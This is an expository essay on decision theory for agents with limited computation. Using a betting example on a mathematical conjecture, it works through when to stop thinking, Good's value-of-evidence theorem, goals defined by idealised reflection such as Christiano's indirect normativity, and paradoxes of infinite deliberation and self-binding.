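| Gain over fleeing at once | 3.6 | 8.6 |

The search is worthwhile if the gain in the last row exceeds the loss from delay. A complete search would bring the expected payoff to 72, a gain of 12.

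The one-step rule fails here. Examining one more path out of billions cannot raise the agent's credence from 0.3 to 0.6, so under this rule no single path is worth examining and the agent flees at once. Horvitz and Klein therefore also give a formula for the value of searching any number of further paths. For each path, it multiplies the chance that the prover will stop there by the payoff of the best action at that moment. It sums these products, adds the payoff of acting after a clean search times the chance of one, and subtracts the payoff of acting now. Horvitz and Klein let every payoff depend on the delay, as in Horvitz's medical examples. They reported no experiments on how well agents do with this formula.

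The bet on the conjecture has the same form. Substituting 0.7 for p and 0.5ⁿ for q in Horvitz and Klein's formula gives the earlier formula for the agent's credence after n clean checks. A wrong bet is 100 units worse than a right one whether the conjecture is true or false, so the threshold is 0.5. The agent's credence starts above this, at 0.7, so only a counterexample can change its choice, whereas the agent deciding whether to fight starts below its threshold and changes its choice only after a clean search.

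The prover has a finite number of paths, so after a complete clean search q is 0 and the credence is 1, whereas in the bet 0.5ⁿ gets smaller with each check but never reaches 0. Horvitz and Klein expected a similar problem in first-order logic, which can also express claims about all or some of the things in a domain. There, the number of paths can grow during the search, so the share already searched may be unknown. They suggest estimating the size of the search from features of the problem.

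### What makes such a credence right?

The bet assumes that a check finds a counterexample to a false conjecture half the time. For a real conjecture, the agent would need some basis for this number. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, recounts the logician Kurt Gödel's example of the claim that, for every n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th digits of pi is not 0. Gödel thought the probability of this claim approaches 1 as we verify it for larger n. The philosopher George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate such a probability, and at which n it would pass 0.999.

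In the bet, we need nine clean checks. For the digits of pi, the number depends on how we think the digits behave. If we treat them as random, the chance that only zeros lie between the 10th and 100th digits is one in 10⁸⁹, so we need to check very few cases to be nearly certain. But nobody has proved that the digits of pi behave like random ones in the long run.

MacFie scores a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims by its average accuracy over a whole class of problems, and weighs that accuracy against the computation it uses. He argues that we cannot judge a credence about one claim by itself, because the best possible credence in a true claim is 1, and a program that always answers 1 would achieve it without any reasoning. He also argues that we cannot judge a method by its worst case, because the safest method would then be to answer 0.5 to every question it cannot solve.

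Horvitz and Klein's credences meet this standard, since they come from frequencies measured over 750 problems. For the bet, a credence of 0.7 would be accurate if about 70% of the conjectures that the agent sees as similar are true. But a conjecture belongs to many classes, such as conjectures about primes or fifty-year-old conjectures, and these may give different credences. Researchers have looked for methods that don't depend on choosing a class, such as *logical induction*, which assigns credences to mathematical claims and revises them as computation continues.

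### Can free thinking do harm?

It may seem obvious that an agent with sensible credences should always think more if doing so uses no time or other resources. Good's 1967 theorem supports the corresponding claim about gathering evidence, though Good was not the first to prove it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the result to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey also proved it, in a note that he never published.

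The first check in the bet shows why free evidence never lowers expected utility. Averaged over the check's two possible results, the bet on "true" will be worth 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 82.4 = 70, the same as now. So if the agent always kept to its present choice, the check would neither help nor harm it. But the agent can also switch to a better action when the result favours one. Having that option can't lower the average, and here it raises the average to 85.

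The theorem concerns averages, so true evidence can still mislead in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so she plans to stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, she will go out, because that is now worth 10 on average. If it turns out to be windy, she gets 6 instead of 8 and would have done better not to learn anything. But beforehand, she should still expect to gain from finding out whether it is raining.

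Pettigrew sets out the conditions that Good's theorem needs. The evidence must be free and true, and exactly one of its possible results must occur. The agent must update by conditioning and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to evidence that the agent does not fully trust, such as the output of a computer that occasionally makes errors.

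The proof tacitly assumes that the agent's present credence equals the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it is to reach each of them. For computation, this is the assumption most likely to fail. It holds in the bet, since 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 0.824 = 0.7. Conditioning guarantees it when the agent knows how likely each result would be if the conjecture were true and if it were false, but agents with limited computing power often don't know this.

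Pettigrew gives an example in which the condition fails. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, and you think each equally likely. If you ask its owner, he will say "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can also take a gamble that gains 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Your credence in teal is now 1/3, so the gamble would lose a third of a unit on average and you should refuse it. If you ask and simply rule out the colour he omits, your credence in teal will rise to 1/2 whatever he answers, and you will take the gamble. You know this in advance, so you should prefer not to ask.

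You could avoid the mistake by considering how the owner chooses his words, because he says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. But this takes more reasoning, which a limited agent may not do.

Something similar can happen when an agent thinks about the conjecture. Suppose the agent in the bet can spend time, without penalty, imagining ways in which the conjecture might fail. Each time it thinks of a plausible way, it halves the odds it gives to the conjecture. The odds start at 7 to 3, so its credence falls from 0.7 to 0.54 and then to 0.37, and after two such thoughts it bets "false". But suppose it could always find two plausible ways, whether or not the conjecture is true. Its thoughts are then no evidence, and by its original credence the bet on "false" is worth only 30, which is 40 less than betting "true" at once. If the agent knows that it reasons like this and can't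 correct for it, it should bet without thinking further.

Ignoring the thoughts would be better than avoiding them, if the agent could do it. But they usually provide some evidence, though weak, because plausible ways for a conjecture to fail may be slightly easier to find when it is false. To give them the right weight, the agent would have to know how often it finds them for true conjectures and for false ones, and working that out may take more computation than it has available.

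Thinking can harm an agent even if its present credence equals the average of its possible future ones. Pettigrew describes someone who has credence 0.5 in rain and will become certain of the opposite of the truth. Her credence is equally likely to move to 0 or 1, so the average is still 0.5, but she will always be wrong. A program with a sign error in its last line would have the same effect. A stronger condition rules this out. If the agent supposes that thinking will bring it to a credence of, say, 0.9, its credence on that supposition must already be 0.9. When this holds for every credence it might reach, thinking that uses no time or other resources never lowers its expected utility.

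An agent can satisfy all these conditions according to its own estimates and still lose, because those estimates are wrong. Suppose the prover in the fighting example uses the measured curve but now faces problems where open paths tend to come late in the search, so a false conclusion survives 40% of the search 80% of the time instead of 20%. After a clean search its credence is still 0.68, and it fights, although an accurate credence would be 0.35. On average it gets 38.4 units with the free search, compared with 60 for fleeing at once. Good's theorem still holds, because it concerns what the agent expects, and this agent expected to gain 3.6. The agent could discover the problem by recording its credences and how the conclusions turned out, since only about 35% of the conclusions it gave a credence of 0.68 would turn out to follow.

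In the bet, free checks would be safe even if the agent were wrong about how often they succeed. After a clean check it makes the same bet it would have made without checking, and after a counterexample it is certain to win. A mistaken estimate can therefore harm it only when checks cost something.

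## What if no amount of thinking can settle the goal?

If the conjecture in the bet is true, the agent could check numbers forever without settling it. One might object that an agent cannot pursue a goal if it can never find out whether it has succeeded. To judge this objection, it helps to know why a calculation might give no answer and what the agent wants the answer for.

### Why a calculation might give no answer

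Some calculations are certain to end, but far too late to be useful. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about giving an AI good goals, gives the example of counting the primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰). A program that tested every number in turn would eventually finish, but the answer has nearly 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so no existing computer could store it.

The number is still easy to estimate. The prime number theorem, which describes how thinly primes are spread among large numbers, leads to a figure that is right to within two parts in 10³⁰. But nobody knows a feasible way to find out whether the number is odd or even, so a sensible credence that it is odd is 0.5. An agent that cared about the approximate number could act almost as if it knew the answer, while an agent that cared whether the number was odd could only guess.

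Other calculations can give only one of two opposite answers. In the bet, a search for counterexamples can only refute the conjecture, and a search for a proof can only confirm it. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a program can list them, some true claims about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms. If the conjecture is one of these claims, the agent could run both searches side by side and never get an answer.

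A calculation can also approach a quantity without ever reaching it. One example is the chance that a program written by tossing coins will eventually stop. A researcher can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the chances of those that have stopped. Her total rises towards the true value and never exceeds it, but she cannot tell how much is missing because some of the programs still running may stop later. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check, provided it proves only true claims, can settle only finitely many digits of this number.

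### Being right, having a proof and changing the world

The agent in the bet wants to be right, and it can be right without ever finding out. Another agent might want a proof. It will know when it has succeeded, since checking a finished proof is routine, but it gains nothing from a lucky guess. Suppose this agent gains 100 units from a proof and loses 2 with each attempt to find one. Its credence in the conjecture is 0.7, but its credence that a proof exists is only 0.5, because a true conjecture may have no proof. If a proof exists, each attempt has a 0.5 probability of finding it.

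After one failed attempt, the agent's credence that a proof exists falls to 1/3, and further failures lower it to 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and 1/33. The expected gain from the next attempt is 50 times this credence. The fifth attempt is worth 2.9 units and the sixth only 1.5, so the agent makes at most five. At the start, this plan is worth 41.5 units on average, even though it has about a 52% chance of ending with no proof and a loss of 10 units. The agent gives up because failed attempts have lowered its credence, unlike the agent in the bet, which stops checking once clean checks have made it confident enough to act.

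A third agent might want the world to match the fact. Suppose it wants a lamp to be on if the conjecture is true and off if it is false, and each of the next hundred days with the lamp in the right state is worth 1 unit. Switching the lamp on today is worth 70 units in expectation. The agent can keep thinking after it acts, so it has no reason to wait for an answer. If it finds a counterexample on the tenth day, it can switch the lamp off and gain a unit on each of the ninety days that remain. Leaving the lamp off while it thinks has an expected value of only 0.3 units a day, compared with 0.7 for leaving it on.

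### A utility function defined by a long reflection

An AI might have a goal of this last type if its designers could not say exactly what they wanted. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed defining an AI's utility by what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. The term *indirect normativity* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means specifying a goal by describing a process that would identify it.

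The definition uses the simplest mathematical model that fits detailed measurements of one person's brain. It then gives this simulated person an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. The person can think for as long as they like, make copies of themselves to work with, and run any simulation, including one of the AI and its world. The number they finally output is the AI's utility, which the AI tries to maximize.

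Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, gives a simpler version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the designer would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The essay also applies the idea directly to actions. This might require the reflection to foresee the consequences of every action, which would be demanding. Christiano replies that the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI, because a consequence cannot guide the AI's choice if the AI cannot anticipate that people would like it.

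If the reflection had a fixed limit on its length, calculating the utility would take a finite but impossibly long time. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post that introduced his proposal, Christiano considers a safety net that would stop any program the person runs after, say, a million years. He rejects it as a permanent rule because he wants the person to be able to run calculations of any length. Without a limit, the goal has unbounded evaluation, and nobody can be sure that the calculation will ever finish. The person might accidentally start a program that never stops, and another participant points out that someone with a perfect virtual world might put off the task forever.

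Another suggestion was to give the imaginary computer an instruction that reports whether any given program will stop, which no real computer can have. This would protect the person from programs that never stop, but it would also put the utility further beyond what a real machine could calculate.

Christiano offered his proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. It is useful here because it is precisely defined but no agent could ever evaluate it directly.

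### Can an agent pursue what it cannot evaluate?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, including calculating digits of pi indefinitely. He allows some exceptions. For example, an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions. Someone who doubts that agents can have unbounded goals could use this exception to argue that a goal nobody can evaluate has no connection to any decision.

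But an agent only needs to compare its actions to decide, and its credences let it do that. The agent in the bet compares 70 units with 30 and chooses "true", and if it finds a counterexample it switches to "false". Its goal affects what it does at every step, although it may never learn whether it has won. People also pursue goals this way. A woman who leaves money to her grandchildren wants them to live well after her death, and she chooses the terms of her will by estimating what would help them.

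Christiano's AI would need an expected value for a number, which is harder to form than a credence in a single claim. *Logical Induction* (2016) defines expected values that let an agent estimate quantities such as the output of a program without running it. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the agent divides this range into equal steps and asks how likely the output is to exceed the bottom of each step. With four steps, it might have credences of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 that the output exceeds 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The average, 0.65, is its estimate of the output. Using more steps makes the estimate more precise.

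Christiano makes a similar argument about his own proposal. People cannot calculate the simulated person's number either, but they can be fairly sure that torturing people would lower it. An AI that could follow this reasoning would also avoid torture. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes such an AI as acting on its best current understanding of its goal while also being motivated to learn more about what the goal is.

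### When the agent has no useful credence

This reply works only if the agent's credences distinguish good actions from bad ones. A commenter on Christiano's post gave an example where they would not. Suppose the designers replace the brain data with its cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but infeasible to reverse. The definition now begins with an exhaustive search for the data that produces this code. The simulated person is the same, so the utility is too. But an AI that has only the definition knows nothing about the person, and cannot conclude that they would object to torture.

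Christiano had already suggested in his proposal that an AI unable to do such reasoning itself could borrow the models that humans use to predict one another, or ask the humans. The commenter doubted that an AI with realistic computing power could form a usable model of a human, even from the original brain data. He also doubted that asking would work, since nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" precisely enough for the AI. So two definitions of the same utility can differ greatly in how much guidance they give.

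The agent in the bet would be in a similar position if it received the conjecture in a code it could not break. Its credence in the conjecture might be 0.5, and no amount of checking would change that. Each bet would then have an expected value of 50 units. The agent could still choose by expected utility, but it would do no better than by tossing a coin.

An agent may also be unable to settle on a single credence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study idealised agents that consider every environment a program could produce. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and the agent cannot identify all of them in advance. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing predictions as total ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions and can value each plan by its worst result across the set.

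In the bet, suppose the agent knows only that its credence should lie between 0.2 and 0.9. The worst-case value is 20 for "true" and 10 for "false". If it has to bet at once, it should toss a fair coin under the rule, which gives an expected 50 whatever the right credence is. Wyeth and Hutter themselves say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify this kind of pessimism. An agent that thought 0.7 was the most reasonable figure in the range would have a good case for betting "true" instead.

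They also prove that if the agent can approximate its utilities and probabilities from below, it can do the same for the worst-case value of its best plan. It evaluates more and more plans, spending longer on each, and keeps track of the highest value found so far. This does not always help it choose, because it never knows how much further each plan's value will rise. If it has shown that one plan is worth at least 60 and another at least 55, the second may still be better.

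An agent also cannot avoid these difficulties by finding a perfect way to assign credences. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that combining logic with probability forces a choice between credences that no program can calculate and credences that are inconsistent. Real agents can only have the inconsistent ones, so calculating the same expected value in two ways may give different answers. Mathematicians apparently cope with this, since they reason about open problems without special difficulty. The credences in *Logical Induction* become consistent in the long run, but the theory does not specify when the credence in a particular claim will be reliable.

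Expected values can also be undefined or infinite when payoffs have no upper limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its evidence. He proves that if the agent's utility grows without limit, at least as fast as some computable function, the expected utility of every action is undefined. Large payoffs also cause trouble if we change the bet to pay 2ⁿ units when the smallest counterexample is in the n-th block of numbers. This has probability 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ, so each block adds 0.3 units to the expected payoff. There are infinitely many blocks, so the expected payoff is infinite, and subtracting the price of a check doesn't change that. The original bet avoids this problem because it never pays more than 100.

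### No limit on the length of a proof

An agent deciding whether to keep looking for a proof would like to know how long the proof might be. No program can calculate, for every statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. If such a program existed, another program could check every possible proof up to that length. If none proved the statement, it would have no proof, so the second program could decide which statements have proofs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

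De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) contains a related result about programs in general. In a numbered list of all programs, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when given the input 0. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many values of n. Running times behave the same way, since a program needs many steps to write out a very large number.

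An agent therefore cannot have a performance profile for proof search that is reliable for every conjecture. Horvitz and Klein's theorem prover could measure its progress because it had a fixed number of paths to search. An agent that has spent a year looking for a proof has no such total, and the shortest proof might be two pages long or too long for any library to hold. The agent could collect statistics on how long mathematicians took to settle similar conjectures. These might be accurate on average, but the agent could not use them to determine whether it was close to this particular proof.

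Searches for counterexamples can be just as hard to forecast. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, up to any whole number above 1, at least half of the numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958. The smallest number at which it fails is 906,150,257, so someone checking upwards from 2 would have tested more than 900 million numbers before finding a counterexample.

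### How the price of a check affects the stopping point

In the bet, every check is equally likely to expose a false conjecture, but Pólya's example suggests that later checks might be less likely to do so. To see how much this matters, let the *undetected chance* be the probability, judged at the start, that the conjecture is false and the first n checks all miss the counterexample. In the bet this is 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ. Suppose it is 0.3/(n + 1) instead.

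In the new version, the first check finds a counterexample to a false conjecture half the time. If it fails, the second succeeds a third of the time, and if that fails too, the third succeeds a quarter of the time, and so on. In both versions, the chance that the conjecture is false and no counterexample has been found is 0.3 before any checks and 0.15 after one. After ten checks, it is 0.0003 in the original bet and 0.027 in the new version.

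The expected gain from the next check is 100 times its chance of finding a counterexample. To calculate this chance, the agent takes the amount by which the check would reduce the undetected chance and divides it by the probability that the first n checks were clean, which is 0.7 plus the undetected chance. For the original bet, the expected gain after n clean checks is

15 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ).

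For the slower pattern, the undetected chance falls by 0.3/(n + 1) − 0.3/(n + 2), which equals 0.3/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing by 0.7 + 0.3/(n + 1) and multiplying by 100 gives

30 / ((n + 2)(0.7n + 1)).

In both cases, the gain from another check falls with every clean check, so the one-step rule gives the best stopping point as long as each check reduces the payoff. If each check deducts 2 units, the agent runs at most four checks in the original bet. Under the slower pattern it runs at most three, because the third gains 3.13 units and the fourth only 1.94. If each check deducts only 0.02 units, the agent runs at most eleven checks in the original bet, the last gaining 0.0209 units, and at most forty-five under the slower pattern, the last gaining 0.0205.

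| Price of a check | Most checks, doubt halves each time | Most checks, undetected chance 0.3/(n + 1) | General limit on the average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 13 | 150 |
| 0.02 | 11 | 45 | 1,500 |
| 0.002 | 14 | 145 | 15,000 |

The last column shows the limit that Hay and colleagues proved on the average number of computations. Perfect information is still worth 30 units, so when each computation lowers the payoff by 0.02 units, the limit is 30/0.02 = 1,500.

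The maximum number of checks grows at very different rates in the two middle columns. When each check halves the remaining doubt, only three or four more checks are justified if the minimum worthwhile gain is ten times smaller, because three or four halvings reduce the gain about tenfold. Under the slower pattern, the gain is roughly proportional to 1/n², so between ten and fifteen times as many checks are justified if the minimum is a hundred times smaller.

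The conjecture covers infinitely many numbers in both patterns, so its infinite range cannot explain why the stopping points differ. It can even be right to think less about a question that can be settled than about one that can't. Suppose the conjecture covers only a finite range of numbers, which twenty checks would search completely, and the counterexample, if there is one, is equally likely to be in any of the twenty blocks. At 2 units per check, a complete search would take 34.3 units on average, since the agent stops if it finds a counterexample, but perfect information is worth only 30. A partial search isn't worthwhile either, because the first check gains only 1.5 units and later checks gain too little more to make up the difference. The agent should therefore bet at once, although twenty checks would settle the question, whereas in the original bet it runs up to four checks that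 can never prove the conjecture.

If ten checks could search the whole range, the first would gain 3 units and the tenth 4.1. The agent should then run all ten unless it finds a counterexample first, and its expected payoff is 82.7 units. The gain rises with each check that finds nothing, because any counterexample must be in one of the remaining blocks, and fewer remain each time.

An agent working on an open conjecture usually doesn't know how quickly its gains from checking will fall. Suppose each check lowers the payoff by 0.02 units and the agent assumes that each one halves its doubt, but the slower pattern is true. After eleven clean checks it stops, believing the chance it is wrong is about 1 in 4,800, when the real chance is 1 in 29. Its expected payoff is 97.3 units instead of 98.7. The opposite mistake loses less. An agent that runs up to 45 checks when eleven would have been enough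 expects 99.4 units instead of 99.8. When checks lower the payoff this little, an agent that can't tell which pattern applies should therefore run more of them than would be best under the halving pattern.

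## Could such an agent think for ever and never act?

In the bet, cutting the price of a check to a tenth justifies only three or four more checks. If checks are free, however, there is no right maximum. Consider a plan to run up to n checks, bet "false" if one finds a counterexample, and bet "true" otherwise. The agent loses only if the conjecture is false and all n checks miss the counterexample, so the plan is worth

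100 − 30/2ⁿ.

A plan with five checks is worth 99.06 units, one with ten is worth 99.97 and one with twenty is worth 99.99997. Adding one more check to any plan makes it better, so no plan is best.

Suppose the agent therefore runs another check after every clean one. If the conjecture is false, it will eventually find a counterexample and win 100. If the conjecture is true, it will never bet and will get nothing. Its expected payoff is 30 units, less than half of the 70 it would get by betting at once. The theorem that an optimal agent stops with probability one doesn't apply here, because it assumes each computation has a cost.

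*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a paper on such puzzles, calls the general pattern a discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in an endless sequence looks reasonable and the sequence seems to be heading towards a good result, but making all the choices leads to a much worse one. In the bet, the value of the plans approaches 100, while checking forever is worth 30.

No payoff here exceeds 100, so this paradox can't be caused by unlimited payoffs, as many in decision theory are. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a similar case in which God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If a longer life is always better for you, but its value never passes some limit, there is still no answer to which lifespan you should choose.

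### A bottle, a bargain and a button

Three well-known puzzles resemble the bet with free checks. The philosopher John Pollock published one in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes it. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. Any day its owner picks to drink it is too early, but if she always waits, she will never taste it.

In another puzzle, which Arntzenius and colleagues call "Trumped", a man named Donald arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. Every evening after that, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. Donald accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell and never collects any of the days he has earned.

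The *procrastination paradox* comes from research on AI systems that build their own successors. In it, an endless line of agents, one for each day, can press a button. Each agent gets 1 unit if it or any later agent presses. Each presses unless it can prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that the second will either press or have a proof that someone after it will. It trusts the second agent's proofs, so it concludes that a later agent will press and leaves the button alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses.

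| | Is there a best choice? | Limit on the payoff | Result of always waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet with free checks | No | 100 units | No bet if the conjecture is true |
| EverBetter Wine | No | Not specified | The owner never drinks |
| "Trumped" | No | None | A day in Hell every day |
| Procrastination paradox | Yes, pressing now | 1 unit | Nobody presses |

The wine case is closest to the bet, but the wine's owner has nothing to discover, whereas the bettor stops waiting if it finds a counterexample. In "Trumped", waiting is painful, and the gain from each deal never shrinks. If a day in Heaven is worth 1 unit, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0, then stopping after n deals gives Donald n units in total, and he can make n as large as he likes.

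The agents in the procrastination paradox gain nothing by waiting, because pressing the button tomorrow is worth no more than pressing it today. They never press because each falsely believes that a later agent will. Each agent's proof of this relies on the next agent's proof, and none of them has a reason to believe that anyone actually presses. The fault is general. Logicians have proved that if every agent in an endless line can prove that whatever the next one proves is true, then all of them can prove some false claims about whole numbers. An agent that is slightly unsure avoids the problem. If its credence that someone later will press is 0.99, it should press now, since pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.99.

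### Predicting one's own choices

Arntzenius and colleagues point out that Donald never asks which later offers he will accept. A deal that would be good if he stopped the next day is bad if he is going to accept every deal after it. Likewise, if the agent expects to keep checking forever, it should bet at once, because 70 units is better than 30.

The agent can't work out when to stop just by looking ahead, though. Suppose it expects to bet after its tenth clean check. At that point it would do better to run an eleventh and then bet, so it should bet after the tenth only if it expects that it would otherwise keep checking forever. But if it ran the eleventh and expected to keep checking forever, it should bet then. So an agent that correctly foresees its own choices cannot make the best choice after every check, and it needs some other reason to stop.

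### A price on waiting

The simplest remedy is a price. Even at 0.002 units per check, the agent runs at most fourteen. A percentage loss also works. If each check reduces the value of winning by 1%, the agent should run another check after a clean one only when

0.99 × (1 − d/2) > 1 − d,

where d is its credence that the conjecture is false. The left side is its chance of winning after one more check, reduced by 1%, and the right side is its chance of winning now. The condition holds when d is above about 0.0198. After four clean checks d is 0.026, and after five it is 0.013, so the agent runs at most five. At the start this plan is worth 95.1 units.

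These prices stop the agent because the expected gain from another check eventually falls below them. A price that shrinks as fast as the gain may never stop it. Suppose the first check costs 10 units and each later one costs half as much as the one before. The expected gains from successive checks are 15, 8.8, 4.8, 2.5 and so on, while the prices are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Another check is always worth its price, so if the conjecture is true, an agent following the one-step rule checks forever, spends almost 20 units and wins nothing.

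Discounting doesn't always give an agent a reason to stop when payoffs can grow without limit. If the wine doubled in value every year, a discount of 1% a year would give its owner no reason to open it. Discounting does give Donald a reason to stop. If he values each day 1% less than the day before it, and refusing a deal ends the offers, he should accept twenty deals and refuse the twenty-first. By then another deal would delay forty days in Heaven, and the extra days would be too far off to make up for the delay.

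A fair theoretical objection is that adding a discount only to make the agent stop changes the problem instead of solving it. An agent that doesn't mind delay has no reason to discount, so the discount gives it a different goal. In practice, though, waiting usually carries a risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance during each check that the other party withdraws the bet and the agent gets nothing. This reduces the expected payoff by 1% per check, exactly as the discount does, and even an agent that doesn't mind delay should take it into account.

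### Deadlines and margins

A deadline also gives the agent a best plan. If it has time for only twenty free checks, it should plan to run all twenty. A limited memory can have the same effect, since the agent must record how far its search has gone. If it has room for only a ten-digit binary number, it can count no further than 1,023 blocks, and after that it might as well bet. The limit must come from the agent's circumstances, because if the agent chose its own deadline, a later one would always be better.

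The agent could instead accept any plan that is nearly as good as possible. A plan's value is always below 100 units, but a plan of five checks comes within 1 unit of that limit, and a plan of twelve comes within 0.01. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adopts a rule of this kind for cases without a best option. It permits any choice within some tiny margin of the upper limit or, if there is no upper limit, any choice whose expected utility is above some very large number.

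This resembles Simon's satisficing, but the agent accepts a good enough option because no option is best, rather than because the best is too hard to find. A smaller margin would always be better, so the choice of margin is arbitrary. When payoffs have a limit, this hardly matters, because an agent that chooses a margin of 1 unit loses at most 1 unit. When payoffs have no limit, for any choice, some other choice is better by as much as you like. Arntzenius and colleagues say that we should then only rank the options. Asking for two years of life is better than asking for one, and so on, but no number is the rational one to ask for.

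An agent that applies the 1-unit margin afresh after each check may run more checks than it planned. Before any checks, a plan of five is worth 99.06. After five clean checks, the bet on "true" is worth 98.7, because the agent has lost the chance that one of those checks would find a counterexample. It would therefore run a sixth. The rule must also require the agent to bet as soon as betting is within the margin, not merely permit it, because running one more check and then betting is also within the margin.

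### Binding oneself

An agent that could commit itself irrevocably could bind itself at the start to run at most twenty checks and then bet. There would still be no best commitment, but the agent would avoid the disaster of never betting. A plan it could revise would not prevent that, because after twenty clean checks the agent would have the same reason as before to run another.

Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate the value of binding with a puzzle they call "Satan's apple". Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a fixed time. She can safely take any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2, the next is worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Suppose Eve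 is sure that taking a piece now won't affect her later choices. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, so she gains by taking this one too. If she isn't, taking it is safe. Either way, she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she ends up with the whole apple and a total of −9.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve has made no mistake. They imagine replacing her with an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so his best advice is to take piece 37. If Eve can bind herself, she can take only the first million pieces. If she can't, they say, her misfortune comes from that inability, not from irrationality.

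Meacham generalizes this reply as the *Binding Principle*, which he rejects. According to the principle, if a theory of choice has a counterintuitive result only for agents that can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He compares this with an excuse some philosophers have made in a different puzzle. Death has an appointment book that predicts, very reliably, whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and the man dies if he goes to the city in the book. Whichever city he leans towards, he has reason to think he would be safer in the other, so one standard theory never gives him a stable answer. The excuse is that if he could toss a coin whose result Death can't predict, he would have an even chance of survival and the problem would go away. But a man with no such coin still needs advice. Meacham argues that telling Eve she would have done well if she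 could bind herself is equally unhelpful.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle: if no rule could save an agent that can't bind itself, we shouldn't blame any particular rule for failing to do so. But some rules can save Eve, including one he calls cohesive decision theory. Under this rule, the agent finds the complete plan, covering every situation it might face, that has the highest expected utility by its initial credences. It then follows that plan in its present situation. If no plan is best, it can use one that is good enough, such as taking the first hundred pieces. It doesn't need to bind itself, because the rule already requires it to act at each step as it would have bound itself to act.

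This rule has counterintuitive results too. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best complete plan is to go and not drink, so the rule recommends going. Defenders of the standard theory can also object that the rule has Eve refuse piece 101, although she would be better off with it whatever else she did. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that people face individual decisions at particular times, and that a standard for whole sequences of choices therefore can't motivate anyone.

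This defence is weaker in the bet than in Eve's case. Eve gains from each piece whatever she chooses later, because Satan keeps offering more even if she refuses one. But betting ends the series of checks, and another check helps only if the agent eventually bets. After five clean checks, a sixth raises its expected payoff by 0.66 units if it bets afterwards. If it abandons its plan for that reason every time, however, its expected payoff falls from 98.7 to 1.3. An agent that sticks to its plan therefore gives up less than 1 unit and avoids a loss of about 97.

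### Stopping at random

An agent that can't keep to a plan might leave the decision to chance. Suppose that after each clean check it bets with probability r and otherwise continues. If r is above zero, it will eventually stop with probability 1, and this policy is worth

100 − 30 × r/(1 + r).

With r = 0.01, the agent expects 99.70 units and, if the conjecture is true, runs a hundred checks on average. A fixed plan of seven checks is worth 99.77, so random stopping does slightly worse with far more thinking. Lowering r always helps until it reaches zero, when the agent checks forever, so there is no best r either.

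When payoffs have no limit, random stopping can have an infinite expected value. Suppose the wine is worth 1 unit for each year of its age, and the owner tosses a coin when it is 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on years old, drinking it at the first head. Her expected value is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + …, an endless sum of ones, yet she is certain to drink the wine eventually. But when the coin comes up heads, she would do better to wait another year, so random stopping also requires some ability to bind herself to the result.

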